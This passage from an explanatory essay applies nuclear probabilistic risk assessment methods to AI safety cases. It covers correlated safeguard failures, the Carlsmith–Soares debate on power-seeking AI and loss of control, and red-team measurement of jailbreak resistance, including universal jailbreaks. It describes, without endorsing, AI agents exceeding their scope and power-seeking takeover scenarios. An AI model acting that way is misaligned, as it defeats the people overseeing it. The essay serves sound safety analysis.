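| Response fails | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.078 |

We assume that K is the only link between the two safeguards, so they fail independently of each other both when K is present and when it is absent. Each average is a weighted sum of the columns. For containment, it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059.

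Suppose two teams test the safeguards separately, each on a representative sample of cases. One finds a failure rate of 0.059 and the other finds 0.078. Both are correct. If the author of the safety case multiplies them, the probability that both safeguards fail comes to:

0.059 × 0.078 ≈ 0.0046

The true probability has to take the two columns one at a time:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.03 + 0.00018 ≈ 0.030

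This is more than six times higher. If the agent exceeds its scope 100 times a year, the safety case predicts one double failure about every two years, but three would occur each year.

The second team's mistake was to measure how often response fails across all cases, when response only matters after containment has failed. K is present in 10% of all cases but in 85% of the cases in which containment fails (0.05 out of 0.059). If the team had tested response only in cases where containment had failed, it would have found a failure rate of 0.030 ÷ 0.059 ≈ 0.51. Multiplying that by the containment failure rate of 0.059 gives the right answer of 0.030.

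A developer could reasonably stop there, since the response team's table has a correct conditional probability. But a problem arises when engineers improve the containment. Suppose they make it much less dependent on the log, so that it fails in 5% of cases with K instead of 50%. The response procedure hasn't changed, so the response team sees no need to test it again.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
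|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.059 | 0.014 |
| Share of those failures with K present | 85% | 36% |
| Response fails, given that containment failed | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Both fail: true probability | 0.030 | 0.0032 |
| Both fail: calculated with 0.51 | 0.030 | 0.0072 |

Reusing the old figure makes the risk look more than twice as high as it is. The staff are as good as before, but K, which used to be present in most of the containment failures that reached them, is now absent from most.

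Here the calculation overstates the remaining risk, which is the safer direction for an error but would still mislead a developer deciding which fix to pay for. The fix cuts the risk by a factor of more than nine, while the calculation shows a factor of about four. The error is dangerous when it understates the risk. A response team that first ran its tests after the fix would report 0.23. If a later software update undid the fix, the containment team might notice and raise its own figure back to 0.059. With the response figure still at 0.23, the safety case would give 0.059 × 0.23 ≈ 0.013, less than half of the true 0.030.

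"Containment failed" merges two states that Kemeny and Snell's rule would keep separate, since response fails with probability 0.6 in one and 0.02 in the other. An interface state that also recorded K would give the right answer before and after the fix, because neither probability changes. However, a developer can only record K if they know about it.

A correct conditional probability is therefore valid for only one version of the system. Nuclear plants change slowly, yet their analysts still put a lot of effort into labels that would stay valid. An AI developer may change a model's safeguards many times during one safety case. Unless the interface state is detailed enough, each upstream change is a reason to measure the downstream figures again.

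### Judging a long chain without data

The two teams in the example could count failures, but many AI risks have no failures to count, so someone has to estimate the probability of each stage by judgment.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an April 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, and estimated a probability of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In outline, the premises are that (1) people will be able to build advanced AI systems that plan and understand the world strategically; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to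 deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control; and (6) the loss of control will be an existential catastrophe.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long warned of such a catastrophe, thought 5% was far too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) gives his quick estimates for the six premises: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. Their product is about 69%. He gets 77% using Carlsmith's condensed version of the argument, which has three premises.

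Six equal probabilities would each be about 61% if they multiplied to 5%, and about 94% if they multiplied to 69%. Neither figure seems unreasonable for a single premise, but over six premises the products differ by a factor of about 14.

Soares objects partly to the method. If someone breaks an argument into n steps and tries to be "reasonably uncertain" about each, the result tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

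This objection is known as the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy*, an explainer that quotes Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates it with an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump would have to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers he had at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%. According to the explainer, a low forecast in August may have been reasonable, and Silver more likely went wrong by assuming that Trump would still have only even odds at the fifth stage after passing the first four.

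A strength that helps a candidate at every stage makes successes correlated, just as a shared fault makes failures correlated. Suppose that one candidate in ten has such a strength and passes each stage with probability 0.9, while the others pass with probability 0.45. The average pass rate at the first stage is about 0.5, and multiplying that rate across six stages gives a 1.5% chance of passing them all. The true chance is 6%, because strong candidates make up a growing share of those who remain. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably one of the strong ones, and has a 59% chance of passing the other two.

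Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that people should not reason in stages at all. He argues that since few people are willing to assign probabilities like 95%, anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by adding more stages. But the multiplication rule is exact, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it. They may fail to imagine properly that the earlier stages have happened, or they may treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it.

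Carlsmith's replies, which Soares published alongside the comments, are mostly about how to choose the stages. Some arguments need several separate things to go right. His example is a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, where multiplying small probabilities is correct. Where one hidden factor drives several stages, Carlsmith would make that factor a separate premise. If Trump's chances depended on his being a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should have asked how likely that was. Adding K to the interface state uses the same method.

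The two men also disagree about how much the stages in this case have in common. Carlsmith suggests that very rapid AI progress, or a generally incompetent response from the world, could link several premises. But he sees little connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon advanced AI arrives. He also thinks three premises are close to the minimum, since advanced AI has to exist, making it safe has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

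The clearest dependence is between the fourth and fifth premises. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage but unable to take over completely. If he is right, the fifth premise is close to certain once the fourth has come true. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising his probability for the fifth premise to reflect a stronger link. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

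Soares also objects that a chain of necessary steps leaves out catastrophes that happen some other way, such as through the accidental release of a dangerous system. Carlsmith accepts that such routes exist but doubts that they account for more than half of the risk. A chain of conditions for survival can likewise leave out other ways to survive. To show how a chain can make survival look unlikely, Soares gives an example in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With made-up probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that survival might not require all three, since even a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem.

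Soares identifies a common mistake but doesn't show that Carlsmith made it to the extent he supposes. Most of the difference between 5% and 77% comes from disagreements about AI itself, such as whether a smaller disaster would lead governments to act in time. Soares's two totals, 69% and 77%, roughly indicate how much the number of stages matters when one person's beliefs stay the same. He attributes this 8-point difference to the fallacy, and it is much smaller than the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

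Safety cases are especially prone to this mistake because their authors usually want to show that harm is unlikely, and a chain of barriers is a natural way to do that. A developer who judges that each of six barriers would fail one time in ten can multiply those figures and claim a one-in-a-million chance that all six fail. But the sixth figure should be the probability that the last barrier fails given that the other five already have. Five failures would be strong reason to suspect that the barriers share a weakness, so it would be unwise to give the last one a 90% chance of holding.

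### Branches that nobody drew

People also misjudge what a diagram leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with fault trees for a car that fails to start. The full tree had seven main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Some participants imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Others did the same using a tree with three of the named branches removed.

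The causes left out of the shorter tree still occur, so they belong under "all other problems". For instance, if people with the full tree put 35 of the 100 cases in the three omitted branches and 5 in "all other problems", people with the shorter tree should put 40 in "all other problems". Participants with the shorter tree raised their figure by far too little and spread most of the missing cases among the branches they could see. Both college students and experienced garage mechanics made this mistake.

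The researchers varied the trees in two other ways. Adding more detail to the branches made little difference. When one branch was split into two, people gave the two parts together more cases than they had given the single branch.

The reason people do this is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may struggle to think of causes they aren't shown, be unsure what the remaining labels cover, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The third explanation ought to concern anyone who reviews a safety case, since the reviewer starts from a diagram that the developer drew.

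The experiment and the multiple-stage fallacy both show that the layout of an analysis can change the answer when the numbers come from judgment. Splitting a list of alternative causes tends to raise their total estimated probability, and splitting a chain of necessary steps tends to lower the product. An analyst who draws many barriers in detail and few ways around them is likely to underestimate the probability of harm for both reasons. Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios is meant to cover what the analyst has left out, but these results suggest that its probability will be too low if someone estimates it by looking at the finished diagram.

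## When different accidents can share one consequence class

The harm model at Surry simulated each release about 2,080 times, combining 16 wind directions with about 130 kinds of weather. The 200 runs of the earlier analyses had produced 18,591 different releases, so modeling all of them would have required about 39 million simulations. NRC's analysts instead sorted the releases into 52 classes and modeled one average release for each class, which required about 108,000 simulations.

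This saving requires analysts to assign the same harm to every accident in a class. Whether that matters depends on how they form the classes and what they want to learn from the result.

### Sorting the releases at Surry

The analysts wanted each class to contain releases that would do similar harm, but they couldn't run the full harm model on every release. A release can also contain 60 radioactive isotopes, too many to compare one by one. They therefore predicted harm with less computation by reducing each release to two numbers called effect weights, one for early deaths from radiation and one for later deaths from cancer.

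For the early weight, the analysts converted each isotope into the amount of iodine-131 that would give the same dose to bone marrow. People receive this dose from the passing cloud, from particles on the ground and from the air they breathe. For each isotope:

equivalent iodine-131 = conversion factor × amount in the core × fraction released × share not yet decayed

The analysts added up the isotopes in each release as an equivalent amount of iodine-131 and read the number of early deaths from a curve. They drew the curve by running the harm model on pure iodine-131 releases of different sizes, using Surry's actual weather and population and assuming nobody evacuated or took shelter. They needed a curve because early deaths have a threshold. Releases equivalent to less than 2 × 10¹⁸ becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of iodine-131 got an early weight of zero.

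Cancer deaths rise almost in proportion to the amount released, so the cancer weight was simpler to calculate. The analysts ran the harm model once for each isotope to find the cancer deaths per unit released. They then multiplied that figure by the amount of the isotope in each release and added up the results across isotopes.

The two weights can rank the same releases differently. If equal fractions of the core's iodine-131 and caesium-137 escape immediately, the iodine counts nearly five times as much towards early deaths, but the caesium counts about thirty times as much towards cancer. The iodine has a half-life of eight days, compared with 30 years for the caesium. With a single weight, the analysts could have put releases that kill within weeks in the same class as those that kill over decades.

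Of the 18,591 releases, 6,820 had the potential to cause both kinds of death. The analysts placed these on a grid, with the early weight on one axis and the cancer weight on the other. The other 11,771 had an early weight of zero, so the analysts only had to divide a single line of cancer weights, running from about 0.00006 to 5,000 deaths. They used a logarithmic scale and made six groups of equal width:

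| Group | Cancer weight (deaths) | Releases | Share of frequency | Merged into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006–0.001 | 349 | 7.9% | Group 2 |
| 2 | 0.001–0.025 | 1,553 | 33.2% | – |
| 3 | 0.025–0.6 | 2,892 | 49.3% | – |
| 4 | 0.6–13 | 1,599 | 2.5% | Groups 3 and 5 |
| 5 | 13–250 | 2,438 | 4.9% | – |
| 6 | 250–5,000 | 2,940 | 2.1% | Group 5 |

They then merged the six groups into three. They dissolved groups 4 and 6 because they accounted for so little of the frequency, and group 1 because its releases do almost no harm.

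The last step was to split each group by the timing of the evacuation. People may leave at least 30 minutes before the release begins, at about the same time, or at least an hour later. Identical releases can do very different harm if one reaches people who are still at home. After this split and a similar treatment of the grid, the analysts had their 52 classes.

The merging raised the estimated harm from the station blackout that NRC followed through the whole analysis. The blackout's release had an early weight of zero and a cancer weight of 2.7, which put it in group 4. Because it was just above the middle of that group, it moved up into group 5, where the weights now ran from about 2.6 to 5,000. The average release in its class contained about 0.6% of the core's caesium, about 67,000 times as much as the blackout released. The harm model calculated 113 cancer deaths for this average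 release, and the analysis assigned that figure to the blackout, about 40 times its own cancer weight.

NRC discusses a different mismatch, in which the blackout has a single late release but the average for its class also includes a small early one, 13.3 hours into the accident. NRC considers the resulting error negligible because the warning to evacuate comes at 6.9 hours and cancer deaths hardly depend on when the release happens.

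The total for the class may still be about right. The analysts weighted each release by its frequency in the average, so overstating the harm from mild accidents roughly offsets understating it for severe ones. But the average is a poor guide to any single accident. The blackout's accident progression bin contributes 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ cancer deaths per year using the figure of 113 deaths, but would contribute about 9 × 10⁻⁸ using 2.7.

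The average harm was also calculated by pooling all 200 runs, so every run uses the same figure even though the mix of accidents within the class varies from run to run. The harm estimate will therefore be too low for a run in which severe accidents are unusually common.

### The release categories of the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study had no effect weights. Its analysts defined release categories by the way the containment fails and by which safety systems still work. These are five of the nine categories that NRC lists for pressurised-water reactors:

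| Category | Accident | Iodine released | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core melts and a steam explosion breaks the containment | 70% | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | Containment bursts from overpressure, then the core melts | 20% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | Core melts through the floor without sprays | 0.08% | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | Core melts through the floor with sprays running | 0.002% | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | Pipe breaks and the containment fails to seal, but the core doesn't melt | 0.01% | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

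The amount of damage to the reactor does not reliably predict the size of the release. In category 8 the core stays intact, but the containment is open, so the accident releases five times as much iodine as category 7. Categories 6 and 7 differ only in whether the sprays run, which changes the iodine release by a factor of 40.

The analysts also had to split category 1 in two. All its accidents release the same fractions of the core, but some release heat 26 times as fast as others. The heat affects how the release disperses in the atmosphere, and therefore how much harm it does.

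The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) criticised how Rasmussen's team had filled the categories in its August 1974 draft. The team had calculated releases only for accidents that begin with a large loss of coolant, then fitted all other accidents into the same categories with little explanation. Yet those other accidents accounted for most of the probability of every category in which the core melts.

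The staff also objected to "smoothing". Because its release estimates were uncertain and some accidents might belong in a neighbouring category, the team adjusted each category's probability using the accidents in the categories next to it. Suppose one category has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year and its neighbour has 10⁻⁷. If the analysts add a tenth of the larger figure to the smaller one, the rarer category becomes eleven times as frequent, and almost all of its frequency comes from accidents they originally placed in the other category. The staff found real cases in which smoothing accounted for most of a category's probability. They would have preferred the team to carry the uncertainty in each release's size through to the consequences.

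Despite both criticisms, the staff agreed with the draft's main conclusion that the risk was very low, and they thought the study had overestimated the frequency of core melts. But errors elsewhere can hide an error in sorting accidents by pushing the total the other way.

### How alike the members must be

Accidents can share a class if they lead to nearly the same distribution of harm. For every member r of a class c, and every level of harm x that matters to the decision:

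P(harm > x | r) ≈ P(harm > x | c)

This is the condition for interface states from the previous section, applied at the last interface.

Two accidents with the same average consequences do not always belong in the same class, for the same reason that Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence. Suppose one release kills ten people whatever the weather, and another kills 1,000 people in 1% of weather conditions and nobody otherwise. Both kill ten people on average, so an analyst who only needs the expected number of deaths can put them in one class. But if a regulator limits how often an accident may kill 100 people or more, only the second release counts against the limit.

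For expected harm, there is a simple bound on the error. Let f be the frequency of a class, and let h_max and h_min be the highest and lowest mean harm among its members. The true average for the class must lie somewhere between the two. If the analyst also chooses a figure between them, the error for that class cannot exceed the frequency times the spread. Adding up the classes gives:

error in total risk ≤ the sum, over all classes, of f × (h_max − h_min)

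The bound depends on the absolute spread, so grouping very different accidents in one class can be harmless. At Surry, cancer weights can stand in for mean harm. After NRC merged groups 1 and 2, the mildest class covers weights from 0.00006 to 0.025, a 400-fold range. Its frequency is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so its bound is only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per year, which gave NRC good reason to merge the groups.

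The blackout's class is more troublesome. Before the split by evacuation timing, its average frequency was 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year and its weights went up to 5,000, so the bound on the error is about 0.017 deaths per year, more than three times the total cancer risk in Observation 4. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the bound covers the case where every accident in the class is the worst one, and NRC knew roughly how common each accident was.

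Still, the bound shows where finer classes would have helped most. If NRC had kept groups 4, 5 and 6 separate, their combined bound would have been about 0.004, a quarter as large. Nearly all of that would have come from group 6, which NRC merged because it was rare. Rarity alone is a weak reason to merge a group whose members could each cause hundreds or thousands of deaths, so it is better to consider frequency and spread together.

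### A representative, an average or the worst case

Every class needs one harm figure or one release to feed into the harm model. An analyst can use a representative member, an average of all the members, or the worst member. Take an invented class of accidents that happens once in 100 years and has three members:

| Member | Harm | Share at first | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $1 million | 90% | 88% |
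| Moderate | $10 million | 9% | 9% |
| Catastrophic | $10 billion | 1% | 3% |

At first, the mean harm is:

0.90 × $1 million + 0.09 × $10 million + 0.01 × $10 billion ≈ $102 million

The catastrophic member accounts for about 98% of this. If its share rises to 3%, perhaps because a barrier earlier in the sequence has weakened, the mean rises to about $302 million. The class still occurs once in 100 years, so someone who monitors only its frequency will see no change, even though the expected loss has tripled from about $1 million to $3 million per year.

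A representative member is one of the accidents in the class, so its details fit together. ONR's *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* (2024) describes analysts assigning representative source terms, or descriptions of a release, to each release category. This works well when the members are alike. In the invented class, an obvious representative is the most common accident, which would put the harm at $1 million and understate the mean by a factor of about 100.

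The average gives the right expected loss for the mixture the analyst used to calculate it. If the mixture changes and the analyst keeps the old average, they will estimate the new risk at a third of its true value. Even the original average may be hard to estimate from experience. After 50 such accidents, there is a 61% chance that none has been catastrophic, and the recorded average would then be only about $2 million.

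Averaging the releases before running the harm model, as analysts did at Surry, can also cause errors. It makes little difference for cancer, because deaths are nearly proportional to the release, but it could be a serious mistake for early deaths. Suppose two equally likely releases are equivalent to 1.0 × 10¹⁸ and 2.6 × 10¹⁸ becquerels of iodine-131. Their average, 1.8 × 10¹⁸, is below NRC's threshold for early deaths of 2 × 10¹⁸ and gives none, although the larger release would cause some. NRC avoided this particular mistake by separating the releases with an early weight of zero from the rest before forming any groups.

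Thresholds also matter earlier in the accident. ONR's *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024) includes an IAEA requirement that designers prevent "cliff edge effects", in which a small deviation in the plant causes a large change in its condition. Accidents on either side of any remaining cliff edge need separate classes, even if they look similar.

A developer or operator who cannot estimate the mixture of accidents in a class is safest using the loss from the worst one, because it remains an upper limit however the shares change. For the invented class, that loss is $10 billion, about 98 times the original mean. If the class still meets the safety target at that figure, nobody needs to estimate the mixture. Otherwise, the figure is little help in making improvements, since cutting the catastrophic share from 1% to 0.1% would remove nearly 90% of the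 expected loss but leave the worst-case figure at $10 billion.

The best remedy for this class is to split it. If the minor and moderate accidents form one class and the catastrophic ones another, the mean harm in the milder class stays at about $1.8 million after the shift. The frequency of the catastrophic class rises from once to three times in 10,000 years, which makes the change visible. The error bound falls from about $100 million to about $90,000 per year. To split the class this way, the earlier analysis must distinguish catastrophic accidents from the others before the harm happens, using some feature of the accident itself.

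### Classes of release and bands of harm

Regulators also sort accidents by their final harm. ONR's Target 8 uses the radiation dose that an accident could give to a person outside the site, measured in millisieverts (mSv). For each band of doses, it sets a basic safety level and a stricter basic safety objective for the total frequency of all such accidents at a facility:

| Dose to a person off the site | Basic safety level (per year) | Basic safety objective (per year) |
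|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 mSv | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1–10 mSv | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10–100 mSv | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100–1,000 mSv | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Over 1,000 mSv | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

ONR's 2024 guide reverses the two column headings. This looks like a mistake, because the safety level is always the higher frequency in the guide's other targets.

A dose band is a result of the harm model, while a release category is an input to it. ONR's definition of a release category covers physical features of the release, such as its height, heat and chemical form. Unlike the dose, these features don't depend on the wind direction or on where people live.

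One release category can contribute to several dose bands. Suppose that a category has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, and that the weather leads to a dose of 10–100 mSv nine times out of ten and 100–1,000 mSv otherwise. The analyst assigns 9 × 10⁻⁵ per year to the lower band and 10⁻⁵ to the higher one. The latter equals the entire safety objective for the higher band, so any other accident in that band would make the facility exceed the objective.

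Sorting by final harm groups accidents that are alike in the quantity the regulator cares about, but it saves no work because the analyst has to calculate the harm first. A band also gives engineers little information about the cause. A pipe break with an open containment and a core melt with working sprays could give the same dose but need different repairs. NRC's effect weights are a compromise between the two approaches, since they sort physical releases by a quick estimate of the harm.

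Keeping the release separate from the harm also helps when the surroundings change. If a town grows or its evacuation plan improves, accidents may move from one dose band to another, but the release categories stay the same and only the harm model needs new calculations. The harm model is harder to transfer between sites than the release categories. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) warned that the Reactor Safety Study's model of radioactive dispersion described reactor sites in general and needed significant refinement before anyone could apply it to a particular site.

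The highest band of Target 8 also groups accidents of very different scale. It includes both an accident that gives one person more than 1,000 mSv and one that does the same to an entire city. ONR addresses this with Target 9, which limits the total frequency of accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The safety level is 10⁻⁵ per year and the objective is 10⁻⁷ per year. Buhl and colleagues give an example of the same kind of limit for AI, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths. Neither limit specifies which physical or digital events belong together.

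## How published AI safety cases and risk models are divided

AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent of the three levels of a nuclear assessment. Some proposals divide the analysis by the parts of the AI system or by the claims in the argument. Others follow events in order, from an attempt to cause harm to the resulting damage.

### Parts of a system and claims in an argument

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, was one of the first detailed proposals for frontier AI safety cases. They divide an AI system into subsystems, assess the risk from each, and then examine how the subsystems interact. Their case covers a fixed period of deployment. According to Feakins and colleagues, AISI researchers later based several safety case sketches on the paper's types of argument.

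Dividing a system into parts helps engineers find out what can fail, but AI models don't divide easily. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares them with a power grid, where an analyst can calculate how often the grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with each round of training. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

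*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the case more broadly, into four linked arguments. These cover the ethics of using the system, the safety of the system as a whole, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. Claims in one argument can depend on claims in another. In a hospital, for example, an AI system might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's is already high. The clinical argument that this is unlikely relies on a technical argument that training penalises such advice. Such links let each team see what the other is relying on, but they don't give the probability that both are wrong at once.

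The claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) form something closer to a chain of stages. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and the developer uses the results to train a model to give correct answers. The developer then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to an equilibrium of this game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
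3. The error rate stays below ε during deployment, even though training continues.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

Here the interface is a single number, the error rate ε. If ε is one in 10,000, a system that makes a million decisions can make 100 mistakes. These might do little damage if scattered at random, but could be disastrous if they all occurred in one critical task. The fourth claim has to hold in both situations, because the error rate doesn't distinguish between them.

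### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows events from the first attempt at misuse to the damage. In its example, an AI assistant could help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that, with safeguards running, the assistant adds less than a set amount to expected annual harm.

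The developer first tests the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. The developer records how long each member takes and how many requests they complete, which gives a curve of requests answered against time spent.

Some safeguards are easier to test separately. Repeatedly banning red team members during the main test would leave them less time to look for weaknesses, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost their account and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long a ban would delay a real user. The developer combines the two results by adding times, so it doesn't have to multiply the failure probabilities of two safeguards.

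The next stage, called the uplift model, converts the curve into harm. For any version of the assistant:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the probability of success after spending time t. The developer calculates this risk with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

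Safeguards reduce the risk in this model by costing people time. Suppose a novice without safeguards to overcome would make Q requests per day, so that r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the novice needs the total time to reach the same probability of success:

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In an invented example, 100 novices make an attempt each year. Without safeguards, 40 of them keep going for 20 days, and each of those 40 has a 10% chance of success, which gives four successes per year on average. Safeguards add 40 days, so reaching the same 10% chance takes 60 days. If only five novices last that long, the average falls to 0.5 successes per year.

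The red team can measure the 40 days, but experts have to estimate how many novices would last 60 days. If that number were ten instead of five, the remaining risk would double. The people who keep going longest may also be the best at getting past safeguards, which would affect the risk too.

### When one person's method helps everyone

The uplift model also assumes that attempts are independent. This is a less serious problem for estimating expected harm, because the expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the average probability of success, even if many of the successes come in the same year. But a regulator who limits the chance of a very bad year would need to know how the attempts are linked.

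The average probability still has to include the years in which safeguards fail for everyone. Clymer and colleagues are especially concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that unlock answers to any request. Suppose that in one year out of ten, such a method spreads and makes the safeguards useless. In that year, the expected number of successes returns to four. The long-run average is then:

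0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85 successes per year

This is 70% more than the original 0.5. The developer in the example therefore promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. If the jailbreak works for only one month of the bad year, the average falls to about 0.53.

Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether a month is fast enough. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit after the safeguards fail completely, because novices need time to make progress. They acknowledge that the one-month period is arbitrary and would be too long for harms someone could cause within days. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. This may be optimistic, since news of a working method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

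The red team's curve connects the test to the harm model, but it doesn't show whether other people can reuse a method. One red team member might spend 60 days finding a universal jailbreak, while another spends 60 days getting past the safeguards one request at a time. Both could reach the same point on the curve, but the next person to use the universal jailbreak would need hardly any time. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by having the red team keep working after deployment and search for methods that other people have shared.

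### Attempts, success and damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a similar formula. Risk is the frequency of attempts, times the probability that the whole chain of events succeeds, times the harm that follows. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
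3. Estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much an AI model would help, such as its scores on benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how the factors would change as the indicators change.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain factor and calculates the total.

Data on harm caused by AI is scarce, so most of the numbers come from experts. Using a version of the Delphi method, a structured way to collect and combine expert judgments, they give a most likely value and a range for each factor. Few people know both AI and the particular risk well, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

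As an invented example, suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is $20 million per year. AI then lets each group make ten attacks and raises the success rate to 3%. If the damage per success stays the same, the total triples:

20 × 10 × 0.03 × $10 million = $60 million per year

But the number of successful attacks rose from two to six, and the four extra ones may be different. If they hit small firms and cost $1 million each, the total is only $24 million. The experts therefore need to estimate the damage again for the attacks that AI makes possible. They can do this in Murray and colleagues' fifth step, which lets them change any factor in the model.

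Narrow scenarios also account for some of the dependence between steps. A skilled attacker is more likely to succeed at every step, so a model that mixed skilled and unskilled attackers would have the same problem as the election forecast. When the scenario specifies the type of attacker, the experts estimate each step for similar people.

Uncertainty about AI can still link the steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the experts think AI will give attackers either a 70% or a 90% chance at every step, with equal probability. If the computer draws a value separately for each step, the average probability of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it draws one value for all ten, the average is:

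(0.7¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 2 ≈ 19%

Surry's analysts avoided the same kind of error by giving similar diesels the same failure probability in each run.

Murray and colleagues intend the method for misuse, manipulation and loss of control. They do not claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. In seven, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems at the time than without AI. The estimated totals were significantly higher again for AI that could reliably complete every task in the paper's benchmarks.

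AI did not consistently give more help to weak attackers or to strong ones. It helped most with initial access (getting into a system), execution (running malicious code) and impact (disrupting or damaging the system), which are three of the 14 types of step in the attack catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American research organisation.

Barrett and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their comparisons are probably more reliable than the totals, because some errors cancel out. If the experts estimate damage at three times its true value both with and without AI, the total will be wrong but the percentage increase will be right. An error that affects only the estimate with AI will not cancel, and that estimate has the least evidence behind it.

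### Bands and Bayesian networks

Wisakanto and colleagues consider precise probabilities inappropriate for many AI risks and use broad bands instead. Assessors start with aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and available tools. They trace how these could lead to harm in society, working forward from the system and backward from the harm. They then assign each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band, and a spreadsheet combines the results into a report card.

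Murray and colleagues describe the suggested formula for likelihood as a product of three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. This is a correct chain of conditional probabilities, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If the assessor knows each probability only to within a factor of ten, the product can vary by a factor of 1,000. Reporting the result as a band shows this uncertainty, but a band this wide may not show whether the risk is above or below a limit.

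Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its direct causes, or "parents", and the probability of any complete outcome is the product of the entries:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

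In the earlier example of an AI agent with an incomplete activity log, the fault in the log would be one variable with arrows to both containment and response. The network would give the correct 3% chance that both fail. After the improvement to containment, the developer would change only the containment table.

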